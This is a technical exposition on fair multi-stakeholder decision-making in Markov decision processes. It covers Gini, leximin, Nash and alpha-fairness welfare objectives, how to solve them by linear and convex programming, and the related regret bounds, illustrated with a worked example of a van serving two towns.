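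The Lagrange multipliers of the n inequalities must add up to 1, since otherwise changing t could raise the Lagrangian without limit. They are therefore welfare weights, here 1/3 for North and 2/3 for South. They also prove that the answer is optimal, because the lowest value never exceeds a weighted average, and V_N/3 + 2V_S/3 is at most 1/3 for every policy. As with the weight of 2 earlier, this weighted sum is the same along the whole slanted edge, so the weights alone do not identify the policy.

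### Gini welfare with one constraint per ordering

Generalized Gini welfare, which gives the largest weight w_1 to the lowest value, is the smallest weighted sum over all n! ways of handing out the weights. To see why, suppose that a larger weight a went to a higher value u and a smaller weight b to a lower value v. Swapping the two weights would change the sum by (a − b)(v − u), which is never positive. The minimum over orderings gives a linear program:

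maximize t subject to Σ_i w_i V_σ(i) ≥ t for every ordering σ of the stakeholders

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, state this program in their appendix. With 10 stakeholders it has about 3.6 million orderings, and with 20 about 2.4 × 10^18. They point out that nobody has to list them. The ellipsoid method solves a linear program using only a routine that finds a violated constraint if there is one, and here that routine is a sort. It ranks the stakeholders from lowest value to highest, gives them the weights in that order and checks this one sum. If the sum is at least t, all the others are too. (The printed version sorts from highest to lowest, which checks the easiest constraint instead of the hardest. With weights 3/4 and 1/4, it would score the vector (1, 0) at 3/4 instead of 1/4.)

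An ordinary solver can use the same check to add orderings one at a time. For the van with weights 3/4 and 1/4, suppose the program starts with only the ordering in which North is worst off. Its solution is (1, 0) with t = 3/4. Sorting the values shows that South is worst off, so the operator adds that ordering and solves again. The new solution is (1/3, 1/3) with t = 1/3, which satisfies the constraint for every ordering.

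### Smaller programs for the same welfare function

The sum of the k smallest values, S_k, satisfies

S_k = max over t of [ k·t − Σ_i max(t − V_i, 0) ].

As t increases, the bracket changes at a rate of k minus the number of stakeholders whose value is below t. It therefore stops rising once t reaches the k-th lowest value, where it equals S_k. For the values 1/2, 1/4 and 0.1 with k = 2, the bracket reaches its maximum at t = 1/4, where it equals 1/2 − 0.15 = 0.35, the sum of the two lowest values.

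Gini welfare is a combination of these sums, namely Σ_k (w_k − w_{k+1}) S_k with w_{n+1} = 0. This gives

maximize Σ_k (w_k − w_{k+1}) · (k·t_k − Σ_i d_ik) subject to d_ik ≥ t_k − V_i and d_ik ≥ 0.

The program can choose the t_k together with x because every coefficient w_k − w_{k+1} is nonnegative. If a better-off stakeholder had a larger weight than a worse-off one, some coefficient would be negative and the method would fail.

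Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, credit *A Compromise Programming Approach to Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013), by Włodzimierz Ogryczak, Patrice Perny and Paul Weng, with solving the discounted Gini problem by linear programming when the model is known.

Another compact form comes from Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*. Handing out n weights to n stakeholders at the lowest total is an assignment problem, and its linear-programming dual is

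maximize Σ_i g_i + Σ_j h_j subject to g_i + h_j ≤ w_i V_j for all i and j.

Adding the n inequalities for any one ordering shows that the objective is at most that ordering's weighted sum. The objective is therefore a lower bound on Gini welfare, and by duality the largest such bound equals the welfare.

| Program | Extra variables | Extra inequalities | Size with 20 stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
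| One constraint per ordering | 1 | n! | 2.4 × 10^18 inequalities |
| Sums of the k smallest values | n² + n | n², plus signs | 420 variables, 400 inequalities |
| Dual of the assignment problem | 2n | n² | 40 variables, 400 inequalities |

When the agent has to learn the transition probabilities, Mandal and Gan's planning step for Gini welfare takes time of order n^O(n) because it includes all n! constraints. They leave a faster method to future work, and the compact programs look like a way to remove the n^O(n) factor.

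Some policy that maximizes Gini welfare randomizes in at most n − 1 states, where n is the number of stakeholders. In the van example, that is one state. Among policies that put the stakeholders' expected returns in the same order, Gini welfare is linear in the occupancy measure, and n − 1 linear inequalities describe the order. The bound then follows from the counting argument for constrained MDPs.

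### What the Gini weights decide

On the slanted edge, as long as North gets at least as much as South, the van's Gini welfare is

w_2 V_N + w_1 V_S = w_2 + (w_1 − 2w_2) V_S.

Serving South raises this only if w_1 is more than twice w_2. With weights that add up to 1, the switch comes at w_1 = 2/3:

| Weights | Welfare at (1, 0) | Welfare at (1/3, 1/3) | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/3 | (1/3, 1/3) |
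| 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | every point between the two |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 1/3 | (1, 0) |

Gini welfare accepts a loss to the better-off town of at most w_1/w_2 units for each unit the worse-off town gains. North loses 2 units for each unit South gains, so a ratio of 3 justifies serving South and a ratio of 1.5 does not. No weights make an unequal compromise such as (1/2, 1/4) the only optimum, because Gini welfare has a kink only where the towns are equal.

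Siddique and colleagues adopt Gini welfare because it meets three conditions of fairness. No alternative should be better for someone and worse for nobody, similar users should be treated similarly, and a transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one should count as an improvement if it does not reverse their order. The weights 0.6 and 0.4 meet all three conditions, but the resulting policy gives South nothing. The transfer condition applies only when the receiver gains exactly what the giver loses, and on the van's edge South gains only half of what North gives up. The experiments by Siddique and colleagues use weights that halve from one user to the next, which for two users is exactly the van's switching point.

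### Waste and the leximin procedure

If the van example has a third stakeholder, a depot guard who earns 0.1 every day whatever the van does, the lowest value can never exceed 0.1. Every policy that gives both towns at least 0.1 is therefore max-min optimal. One such policy stays in North with probability 0.15 and in South with probability 0.3. It gives everyone exactly 0.1 and keeps the van on the road 80% of the time.

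Leximin excludes this policy, because the second-lowest value could be higher. A series of linear programs finds the leximin optimum:

1. Maximize t subject to V_i ≥ t for every stakeholder who is still open, while each settled stakeholder keeps at least the value already settled.
2. For each open stakeholder, maximize that stakeholder's value alone, subject to the same floors at the optimal t.
3. Settle at t everyone whose maximum in step 2 is no higher than t.
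4. Return to step 1 until nobody is open.

Step 3 always settles at least one stakeholder. If each open stakeholder could exceed t under some policy, averaging the occupancy measures of those policies would put all of them above t, which contradicts step 1. With n stakeholders, the procedure solves at most n + n(n + 1)/2 programs, or 230 for 20 stakeholders.

In the example, the first t is 0.1. In step 2, North could get up to 0.8, South up to 0.45 and the guard only 0.1, so only the guard's value is fixed. The next round gives both towns 1/3, and the result is (1/3, 1/3, 0.1).

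Step 2 is needed because someone whose value equals t in the solver's answer may still be able to get more. In the first round, a solver that returns vertices can give the towns (0.1, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.45), and in each case at least one town at 0.1 could get more. If we skipped step 2 and settled everyone whose value equals t, the first answer would lead us to settle everyone and keep the wasteful policy. With the second answer, we would settle South at 0.1 and leave North with 0.8.

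Multipliers give a valid shortcut. A stakeholder whose inequality has a positive multiplier gets exactly t in every optimal solution, so the operator can settle that stakeholder without a further test. The multipliers of the open stakeholders add up to 1, so at least one is positive. Each program therefore settles at least one stakeholder, and n programs are enough. In the first round here, the guard's multiplier is 1 and the towns' are 0.

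With the sums S_k, the operator does not need to identify who is tied. The operator maximizes S_1, then S_2 while keeping S_1 at its best value, then S_3 while keeping S_1 and S_2 at the values already found, and so on.

Rounding errors carry over between rounds in all of these procedures, because each round uses the previous answers as constraints. If the solver rounds t up slightly, the next program may have no solution. If the operator loosens the constraint to be safe, the others gain by making the settled stakeholder worse off, at a rate equal to the constraint's multiplier. If errors grow tenfold each round, an error of one millionth in the first round becomes about 1 in the seventh. Rounding also makes it hard to tell in step 3 whether a maximum just above t is a real gain or noise.

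A single Gini program whose weights decrease fast enough gives the leximin answer without solving in rounds. For the van, any ratio above 2 between consecutive weights is enough. But if each weight is a thousandth of the one before, the seventh is 10^−18 of the first, which is below the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic.

### The objection that only the worst off count

Siddique and colleagues criticize max-min for focusing on a single user, which can leave gains for the others unused. The guard example shows they are right, and leximin fully answers that part of their objection.

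Max-min can still require a large loss for one town in exchange for a small gain for the other. If the drive to South took five days instead of one, each unit for South would mean 32 fewer for North. Max-min would then give each town 1/33, or about 0.03, when North alone could have 1. Leximin chooses the same point. Gini welfare does so only if the weight on the worse-off town is more than 32 times the weight on the better-off town.

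Supporters of max-min accept this consequence. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the usual source for the idea, argues that people who did not know what position they would hold in society would give priority to the worst position. But Rawls was writing about society's basic institutions, and the argument is weaker for a van route because a town can make up for poor service in other ways.

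Max-min also usually depends on more than one stakeholder, because who is worst off changes with the policy and several stakeholders usually tie at the optimum. In the original example, both towns have positive weights, 1/3 and 2/3. The result does depend on the units of each stakeholder's reward, which a later section discusses. The Nash welfare optimum does not depend on these units, and Mandal and Gan derive Nash welfare from a set of axioms that max-min and Gini welfare fail, as the next section explains.

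### Gini welfare without a known model

The 2020 paper by Siddique and colleagues extended Gini welfare to deep reinforcement learning, where the model is unknown or too large for a linear program. For discounted rewards, it shows, as earlier sections did using occupancy measures, that stationary randomized policies are sufficient but the best one depends on the starting state.

In the van example, the max-min policy leaves the starting town with probability 1/2 each day, whether that town is North or South. An operator who solves the problem afresh each morning therefore leaves either town half the time. The values become 3/8 and 1/8, so the lowest drops from 1/3 to 1/8.

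The paper makes two further claims about long-run averages in models where the agent can get from any state that matters to any other. One is that some stationary policy is again optimal. The van is a counterexample, because no stationary policy gives both towns a long-run average of 1/2, as an earlier section showed.

The other is that a policy optimal for discounted rewards becomes nearly optimal for long-run averages as γ approaches 1, but the paper's error bound requires the policy to settle down quickly enough. The van's policy never meets this condition, because it settles more slowly as γ rises. With weights 0.75 and 0.25, its discounted optimum leaves North with probability 1 − γ and then stays in South. Its long-run averages are therefore (0, 1) for every γ, which gives a Gini welfare of 1/4 when almost 1/2 is possible.

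The learning method for policy gradients is simple. The algorithm estimates the current value vector, sorts it, gives the largest weight to the user who is worst off at that moment, and improves the policy for the weighted reward. The paper tests this on two standard algorithms and adapts a third, DQN, which learns the value of each action. The tests cover three simulated problems:

- protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat (two stakeholders)
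- controlling the lights at an eight-lane intersection (four directions)
- dividing bandwidth among 16 computers in a data centre

On all three problems, the Gini versions had higher Gini scores and less inequality between users than the standard algorithms, which maximize the average. These results are averaged over 50 training runs for the first two problems and 20 for the third. Because the Gini versions were trained to maximize the Gini score, the loss in the average is more informative. The total for the two species was lower, and the paper calls the loss for the traffic lights limited. The DQN version, which does not randomize, did well on the species problem but worse than the randomizing methods at the intersection. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.99999 made little difference at the intersection, so the van's problem with long horizons did not occur there.

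### When the stakeholders are interchangeable

The repair crew from an earlier section looks after many sites that share only the crew's time. This is a weakly coupled MDP, a collection of small MDPs that evolve independently under shared resource limits. If each site is a stakeholder, maximizing Gini welfare is a linear program with one variable for each joint state and action. This program is too large to solve directly, but symmetry makes it much smaller.

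Tu and colleagues assume that the small MDPs are identical, use the same resources and have a starting distribution that does not depend on their labels. Relabelling the sites in any of the n! possible ways therefore leaves a policy's welfare unchanged. The average of the n! relabelled policies' occupancy measures belongs to a policy that gives every site the average of what the sites received under the original policy. Because the welfare function is concave, this policy's welfare is at least as high as the original's. The first section's result that, when participants are interchangeable, a policy that treats them alike and has the largest total is optimal rests on this argument.

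The program then only needs to record how many sites are in each condition. For 40 sites that are good, worn or broken, there are 861 possible combinations of counts instead of about 1.2 × 10^19 states. With at most one repair a day, the linear program has 3,321 variables instead of about 5 × 10^20.

The 2024 experiments replace ageing machines with three conditions each, at a discount factor of 0.95 and with weights that halve from one machine to the next. The scores are Gini welfare without the factor 1 − γ, so the highest conceivable score is 20:

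| Machines | Exact optimum | Learned policy | Whittle index | Each machine in turn | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.19 | 14.12 | 14.07 | 10.05 | 9.67 |
| 3 | 14.08 | 13.95 | 13.75 | 11.67 | 10.13 |
| 4 | 13.94 | 13.64 | 13.27 | 12.03 | 9.74 |
| 5 | 13.77 | 12.96 | 12.47 | 11.87 | 8.95 |

The Whittle index is a classical rule that computes a priority for each machine separately. The learned policy, a neural network trained on the counts, beats the Whittle index in every row but falls about 6% short of the optimum with five machines. Training one network on two to five machines together narrows that gap to under 4%. With a different cost structure, both methods come within 0.1 of the optimum. Replacing each machine in turn divides the repairs equally but does much worse than the optimum, because it repairs machines that do not need it.

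In 2026 Tu and colleagues added a central platform with its own state and reward, such as a taxi company that sets prices while its drivers compete for the same passengers. The objective is the platform's value plus a multiple of the drivers' welfare, and under symmetry the welfare term again reduces to the drivers' average. They applied this to a simulator built from New York taxi records, with 15 zones and between 60 and 300 taxis. They trained the network on the platform's value and the drivers' average, then evaluated the drivers' outcomes with several welfare functions.

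A policy based on counts specifies only how many idle taxis to send to a zone. The platform must then pick the drivers by a lottery that ignores their labels. If it always picked the lowest-numbered taxis, the total would stay the same, but the drivers would lose the equal treatment that the proof requires.

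## Nash welfare as a convex program (2020s)

Nash welfare makes an unequal compromise between the two towns the only optimum, which no choice of Gini weights can do. It does so because the weights it implies change with the outcome, and an additional unit counts more for a stakeholder who has gained less. Maximizing Nash welfare over occupancy measures is a convex but nonlinear program.

In 1950 John Nash proposed that a bargain between two people should maximize the product of their gains, and Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended this to larger groups in 1979. In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale studied a market in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for divisible goods. When the budgets are equal, the market equilibrium maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the buyers' utilities, which is equivalent to maximizing their product. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025)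 describes the Nash welfare program for MDPs as a sequential version of Eisenberg and Gale's program. Frank Kelly used the same objective in 1997 to share the capacity of communication networks and called the result proportional fairness. Hall and colleagues list the internet and the scheduling of mobile base stations among the systems that apply it at scale.

### The program and its solvers

If d_i is stakeholder i's disagreement value, the program is

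maximize Σ_i log( Σ_{s,a} r_i(s,a) x(s,a) − d_i )

over all x in the occupancy polytope. The expression inside each logarithm is the stakeholder's gain, V_i − d_i, which is linear in x. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, and so is a sum of concave functions. (Maximizing the expected product of realized totals is a different problem, which a later section covers.)

The product has the same maximizer but is not concave. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), it is 0 at the value vector (0, 0), 1/9 at (1/3, 1/3), and 1/36 at their midpoint, which is half the average of the endpoint values. Its gradient is also zero wherever two stakeholders have no gain, so gradient ascent can stall at a policy like "move every day".

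Conic solvers accept the logarithms almost directly. The operator adds a variable t_i for each stakeholder, maximizes Σ t_i and requires e^(t_i) ≤ V_i − d_i, a type of constraint known as an exponential cone. Another option is to maximize the geometric mean of the gains, which is concave and has the same maximizer. For two gains g and h, the geometric mean is at least t ≥ 0 exactly when t² ≤ gh, which is the same as

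√( (2t)² + (g − h)² ) ≤ g + h.

This is a second-order cone constraint, which many solvers support. Handling four stakeholders takes three such constraints, one for each of two pairs and one that combines the two results. With three stakeholders, t is the fourth factor, since t⁴ ≤ g_1 g_2 g_3 t means t³ ≤ g_1 g_2 g_3.

When the model is known, linear programming can compute the best policy for max-min and Gini welfare. Mandal and Gan say the same of Nash welfare in their main text, but their appendix gives a logarithmic program for it, which no linear program with rational data can replace exactly in general. Suppose a garage in North earns 1 for every day the van starts there, whether the van then stays or leaves. With the garage as a third stakeholder and no disagreement values, the Nash optimum gives South (3 − √3)/6, or about 0.211. This optimum is unique and irrational, whereas a linear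 program with rational data always has a rational optimal solution.

However, linear programming can approximate the optimum as closely as the operator likes. The logarithm lies below each of its tangent lines, so the operator can replace log g with the lowest of several tangents. If the tangent points are 10% apart, the error is at most 0.00114 per stakeholder, and 74 tangents cover all gains from 0.001 to 1. With two stakeholders, the resulting product of gains is within 0.23% of the maximum. *New Convex Programming Technique for Nash Social Welfare and Scheduling* (Feng, Hu and Li, 2026) also gives a linear program of polynomial size for a related problem, with a loss of at most ln(1 + ε) in the logarithmic objective.

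Feng and colleagues divide items that can't be split, and for these the linear program is only a relaxation. Brown, Laddha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximation Algorithms for the Weighted Nash Social Welfare* that finding the best division is NP-hard. Feng and colleagues guarantee a result within a factor of about 1.445 of the best. An MDP avoids this difficulty because a policy can randomize or alternate. If the van had to follow a stationary deterministic policy, one town would always get nothing, so the product would always be zero.

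### Stakeholders who cannot gain

Suppose a flood closes the road while the van is in North. South then gets nothing under any policy, so the product is always zero and the logarithmic program has no finite value. "Always stay" and "try to leave every day" tie, although North gets everything under the first and nothing under the second. Mandal and Gan note that a Nash-optimal policy is also max-min optimal in such cases, but this is true only because every policy is optimal by both criteria.

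The max-min program from the previous section, applied to the gains V_i − d_i, shows in advance whether this problem arises. If its optimal floor t is positive, everyone can gain at once and the logarithmic program works. If t is negative, no policy gives everyone their disagreement value. If t is zero, the operator maximizes each stakeholder's value in turn while keeping the others at or above their disagreement values. For any stakeholder who still cannot gain, the program keeps the constraint V_i ≥ d_i and omits the logarithm. The rest can all gain together, by the averaging argument behind the leximin procedure. With the road closed, South drops out of the sum of logarithms and the van stays in North.

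### Weights and proportional gains

Let V* be the optimal value vector and g_i = V*_i − d_i the gains. Now mix a small share t of any other policy's occupancy measure into the optimal one. Stakeholder i's gain becomes g_i + t(V_i − V*_i), so the sum of the logarithms starts to change at the rate

Σ_i (V_i − V*_i) / g_i.

This rate is at most zero for every policy, since otherwise the mixture would improve on the optimum. Conversely, because the objective is concave, a value vector is optimal if the rate is never positive.

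Rearranging gives Σ V_i/g_i ≤ Σ V*_i/g_i, so the Nash solution also maximizes a weighted sum of the values, with weights w_i = 1/g_i. These are welfare weights, like the multipliers on explicit promises, but nobody has to set a promise first. Since w_i g_i = 1, every stakeholder has the same weighted gain, just as buyers in Eisenberg and Gale's market spend equal budgets.

Each term in the rate is also the fraction by which stakeholder i's gain would grow or shrink under the other policy, so no other policy makes the average of these fractions positive. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, define proportional fairness by this inequality, with gains measured from zero.

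It also yields a guarantee for each individual. Adding n, the number of stakeholders, to both sides gives

Σ_i (V_i − d_i) / g_i ≤ n.

If the other policy leaves nobody below their disagreement value, no term is negative, so no single term can exceed n. Everyone therefore gets at least 1/n of the largest gain they could have under any such policy. Mandal and Gan state a weaker theorem, that each stakeholder gets at least 1/n of their value under the max-min policy, but their proof gives the stronger version because it bounds the ratio for every policy.

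They show that even the weaker bound is tight. Their example has two stakeholders and one state. One action gives both stakeholders 0.1, and the other gives the first 0.01 and the second 1. The max-min policy always takes the first action. The Nash welfare policy takes each action half the time, which lowers the first stakeholder's value from 0.1 to 0.055 and raises the second's from 0.1 to 0.55. If 0.1 is replaced by ε and 0.01 by ε², the ratio of the first stakeholder's value under the Nash welfare policy to the max-min value approaches 1/2 as ε approaches zero.

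### One value vector, possibly many policies

The optimal value vector is unique because the logarithm is strictly concave. If two policies with different value vectors were both optimal, the average of their occupancy measures would have a higher sum of logarithms, so neither would be optimal.

Kim and colleagues also claim that the optimal occupancy measure x is unique. This does not follow, because the objective is strictly concave in the values but not in x. If two equally good roads lead from North to South, each split of the trips between them gives the same values but a different x.

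They are right that solving an ordinary MDP with the weights 1/g_i need not recover the Nash policy, for the same reason that Lagrange multipliers may not determine the policy. Their remedy is again a strictly convex penalty, which here measures how far the policy's occupancy measure differs from the distribution of the agent's training data.

### The van example

With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the best policies lie on the edge V_N + 2V_S = 1, so the product is V_S(1 − 2V_S). It is largest at V_S = 1/4, which gives the optimum (1/2, 1/4). The van reaches this optimum by staying in North with probability 2/3 each day and never leaving South. Each town gets exactly half of its maximum possible value, which is the minimum that the guarantee allows for two stakeholders.

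The weights are 2 for North and 4 for South. Every point on the edge has the same weighted sum, 2V_N + 4V_S = 2, so the average proportional gain from moving along the edge is zero. At the max-min point (1/3, 1/3), for example, North has a third less and South a third more.

The weights also prove that the answer is optimal. Since log z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, any positive weights satisfy

Σ log g_i ≤ Σ w_i g_i − n − Σ log w_i,

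and the dual program for an ordinary MDP bounds the weighted sum on the right. For weights 2 and 4, v(North) = 4 and v(South) = 8 satisfy the dual inequalities, so the weighted sum is at most 2. The right side is then −log 8, and no policy has a product above 1/8. Weights of 2 and 3 give a valid but looser ceiling of 1/6. (The dual program in the appendix of Mandal and Gan also requires the weights to add up to at least 1. That condition belongs to the max-min program, and it excludes the correct weights when the values are large.)

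As with constraints, an operator who re-solves the problem each morning gets a worse result. The van then stays with probability 2/3 in either town, which gives values of (8/15, 2/15). Their product drops from 0.125 to about 0.071.

### Choosing the disagreement point

The disagreement point changes the answer even when the attainable values stay the same:

| Disagreement point | Nash solution | Weights | Chance of staying in North each day |
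|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/4) | 2 and 4 | 2/3 |
| (1/2, 0) | (3/4, 1/8) | 4 and 8 | 6/7 |
| (0, 1/4) | (1/4, 3/8) | 4 and 8 | 2/5 |

In each case the towns first receive their disagreement values, and the rest of the total V_N + 2V_S is then split equally, with each unit for South counting as two. If North's disagreement value rises by 0.1, North ends up with 0.05 more and South with 0.025 less, so each town has a reason to exaggerate what it would get without an agreement. A disagreement point based on current service can also preserve an unfair arrangement. If the van now stays in North permanently, the point is (1, 0), and the only admissible policy is to keep the van there.

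Hall and colleagues call the disagreement point a benchmark and suggest fallback policies, minimal service, or performance during a failure as candidates. An operator can at least observe or compute these, so they are harder to exaggerate.

Hall and colleagues also let the operator raise each gain to a power c_i, which reflects ownership, priority or the number of people a stakeholder represents. In the program, c_i multiplies the logarithm of that gain. If North counts twice, the solution moves to (2/3, 1/6). Brown and colleagues trace such weighted versions to 1970s bargaining theory and mention uses in water allocation and climate agreements.

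Leaving out the powers is also a choice about how to weight stakeholders. If North registers as two districts with identical rewards, its gain enters the unweighted product twice, which gives the same result, (2/3, 1/6). Max-min welfare does not change when a stakeholder is duplicated.

### Four axioms that single out the product

Mandal and Gan argue for Nash welfare by listing four properties that a fairness measure for MDPs should have, with gains measured from zero:

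- A policy that gives someone more and nobody less ranks higher (Pareto optimality).
- The ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each stakeholder's values under them (independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality).
- Renaming the stakeholders changes nothing (anonymity).
- If a policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two policies' occupancy measures ranks equal to it (continuity).

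They prove that if every state has at least four actions, any measure with these properties ranks policies in the same order as the product of the values. Max-min welfare violates the Pareto and ratio axioms, and Gini welfare violates the ratio axiom for any choice of weights.

Under the ratio axiom, adding the same amounts to both policies' log-values does not change their ranking. Given continuity and the Pareto axiom, the ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the logarithms, and anonymity makes the weights equal. The proof adapts Kaneko and Nakamura's 1979 argument. It needs four actions because two represent the value vectors being compared, and the other two serve as a very good and a very bad reference point.

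One of their counterexamples shows that max-min welfare violates the ratio axiom. Suppose one policy gives two stakeholders (1/2, 1/2) and another gives them (3/4, 3/8). Max-min welfare ranks the first policy higher. Multiplying the second stakeholder's rewards by four changes the vectors to (1/2, 2) and (3/4, 3/2), and max-min welfare then ranks the second policy higher, although each stakeholder's ratio between the two policies is unchanged. The product is larger for the second policy in both cases.

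This reversal is a defect of max-min welfare if the second stakeholder merely switched to smaller units. If the stakeholder really became four times better off, giving more attention to the other one is reasonable. The theorem is therefore a strong argument for Nash welfare only when the operator cannot compare the stakeholders' units. The operator probably can compare them when two towns both count days of service by the same van. The axiom also treats zero as the disagreement point, and its ratios are undefined when a value is zero. The proof constructs its ranking only for positive values.

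### Regret and the size of the product

Mandal and Gan also consider an agent that does not know the transition probabilities. It acts for T episodes of H steps each, and its regret is the total amount by which the welfare of its policies falls short of the best possible. With S states and A actions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, they prove these bounds:

| Objective | Regret of their algorithm, at most | Regret no algorithm can avoid |
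|---|---|---|
| Max-min or Gini | H² S √(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Nash | n H^(n+1) S √(AT) | n (H/2)^n √(SAT) |

For max-min welfare, a looser measure saves a further factor of H. Like the measure Efroni and colleagues used for constraints, it lets good episodes make up for poor ones.

The Nash regret bounds grow quickly with the number of stakeholders. Mandal and Gan's intuitive explanation is that each stakeholder's value is a total between 0 and H, so the product of n values can be as large as H^n. With 20 steps and ten stakeholders, H^n is about 10^13, so missing that maximum by one part in a million would count as a regret of ten million in a single episode. A large bound therefore doesn't necessarily mean that learning is hopeless with more than a few stakeholders.

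The exponential growth in the lower bound comes entirely from this scale. In the models used to prove the bound, all stakeholders have the same reward, and the best product is about (H/2)^n. Dividing the bound by that product leaves n√(SAT), which grows only linearly in n. Using the geometric mean instead of the product removes the factor of n as well, because the geometric mean for identical stakeholders equals the value of any one of them. Learning in these models is then exactly as hard as with a single reward.

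Rescaling helps less with the upper bound. Dividing it by H^n leaves nHS√(AT), but if ten stakeholders can each get only H/2, the best product is only about a thousandth of H^n. When each stakeholder is limited to H/2, the number of episodes needed to get close to the best product under this bound still grows at least fourfold with each additional stakeholder. This is because the proof converts an error in one value into an error in the product using H in place of everyone else's value.

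Ju and colleagues avoid this growth by measuring regret in the sum of the logarithms. The leading term of their regret bound for Nash welfare is nH²S√(AT)/ε, where ε is a lower bound on every stakeholder's value. (The factor is n in their theorem but n² in their introduction.) If the sum of logarithms is 0.01 below its best value, the product is about 1% below its best, whatever n is. Their bound assumes that every stakeholder earns at least ε/H at every step. The van example violates this assumption, since neither town earns anything on a day the van moves. Some such assumption is hard to avoid, because a tiny error in a value near zero can change its logarithm by a large amount.

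### α-fairness

Nash welfare belongs to a family of objectives that Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand introduced for communication networks in 2000. Ju and colleagues apply it to MDPs by maximizing

Σ_i V_i^(1−α) / (1 − α)

for a chosen α > 0, with Σ log V_i at α = 1. Each term is concave in V_i, so this is again a convex program over occupancy measures, and the implied weights are V_i^(−α). At α = 0 the objective is the utilitarian sum, and as α grows the solution approaches max-min.

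On the van's edge, the optimum is where South's weight is twice North's, which means V_N/V_S = 2^(1/α):

| α | (V_N, V_S) | Chance of staying in North each day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1/2 | (0.667, 0.167) | 0.8 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.667 |
| 2 | (0.414, 0.293) | 0.586 |
| 5 | (0.365, 0.318) | 0.535 |
| ∞ | (0.333, 0.333) | 0.5 |

Every compromise on the edge between (1, 0) and (1/3, 1/3) is the unique optimum for some α. But α is harder to explain to a town council than a guaranteed number of days of service. Large values of α also make the program harder to solve numerically, since at α = 5 a stakeholder with a value of 0.01 has a weight of 10^10.

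If the transition probabilities are unknown, the program multiplies them by the unknown frequencies and is no longer convex. Ju and colleagues instead use variables z(s,a,s′), the probability at each step of being in state s, taking action a and moving to s′. Upper and lower limits on the transition probabilities are then linear inequalities in z, which makes the program convex again. Their regret bound is proportional to ε^(−α). They say this factor falls as α rises, but that is true only if ε is above 1, and the factor rises with α if some stakeholder's guaranteed total is below 1.

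Kim and colleagues optimize the same family of objectives from a fixed dataset. They used a small grid world with three goals, where each stakeholder cares about only one goal, and trained on 300 runs of a policy that moved at random. The Nash policy earned a total of 0.082, about 5% less than the 0.086 earned by the policy trained to maximize the total. On Jain's index, where 1 means perfect equality, the Nash policy scored 0.996 and the other scored 0.5. The loss in total is this small partly because the goals lie at similar distances from the start. In the van example, where South is a day's drive away, the Nash policy's total is a quarter below the maximum.

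## Learning policies for concave objectives (from 2019)

The convex programs for Nash welfare and α-fairness need every transition probability as input. Concave-utility reinforcement learning also maximizes a concave function F of the occupancy measure x, but the agent learns by acting in the real environment or a simulator. Most of its methods use ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes a single expected total reward, and change the reward as the policy changes.

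### One ordinary MDP per round

In 2019 Elad Hazan and co-authors studied an agent that has no reward yet and should explore by spreading its time as evenly as possible over the states. They adapted a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe had published in 1956. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of F at the current x. It has one entry for each state and action, so it can serve as a reward function.
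2. Find a policy that maximizes the expected total of this reward, using any method for ordinary MDPs.
3. Mix the new policy's occupancy measure into x with some share t.

Close to x, F is almost linear, and the gradient reward measures its slope.

For a welfare function, the gradient reward is Σ_i w_i r_i(s,a), where w_i is the rate at which welfare rises with V_i. For Nash welfare, w_i = 1/(V_i − d_i), as in the previous section. The agent therefore needs to estimate only one value per stakeholder, whereas Hazan's exploration objective requires estimating the time spent in every state.

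Each round also gives an upper bound on the remaining improvement. F is concave, so it never rises above its tangent plane at the current mixture. The best value of F therefore exceeds the current value by at most the new policy's score under the gradient reward minus the current mixture's score under the same reward.

### Two rounds with the van

Suppose the van starts with the policy of an untrained learner, which tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether to stay or move. Its values are (3/8, 1/8). With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the weights are 8/3 for North and 8 for South. "Always stay" then scores 8/3 and "go South and stay" scores 4, so the second is the best response. Mixing it in with share t gives values of 3(1 − t)/8 and (1 + 3t)/8, whose product is largest at t = 1/3. The next round works the same way:

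| Round | Weights | Best response | Share t | Values afterwards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | (3/8, 1/8) | 0.047 |
| 1 | 8/3 and 8 | Go South and stay | 1/3 | (1/4, 1/4) | 0.063 |
| 2 | 4 and 4 | Always stay | 1/3 | (1/2, 1/6) | 0.083 |

The maximum product is 1/8. The best response alternates between two policies, and after k rounds the product is k/(k + 1) of the maximum, so getting within 1% takes 99 rounds. After round 2 the weights are 2 and 6, the best response scores 3, and the mixture scores 2. The sum of logarithms is therefore at most 3 − 2 = 1 below its maximum, and the actual shortfall is about 0.41.

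Progress is slow because the method never fully discards its early policies. After two rounds, the van's coin-tossing policy still makes up 4/9 of the mixture. An operator who stores the policies can instead recompute all the shares in each round, as column generation does. With the two best responses already found, this gives the exact optimum, (1/2, 1/4).

The size of t also has to be chosen carefully, because a common schedule sets t to 1 in the first round. That would replace the starting policy with "go South and stay", making North's value zero and its logarithm minus infinity.

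Max-min welfare causes a different problem because it has a kink wherever the lowest values tie. At (1/4, 1/4), mixing in "always stay" lowers South's value, and mixing in "go South and stay" lowers North's. No single mixing step raises the lowest value, so the method stops there, although (1/3, 1/3) is attainable.

### A game between a policy and a reward

A concave function is the minimum of its tangent planes. For the logarithm,

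log g = min over w > 0 of (w·g − 1 − log w),

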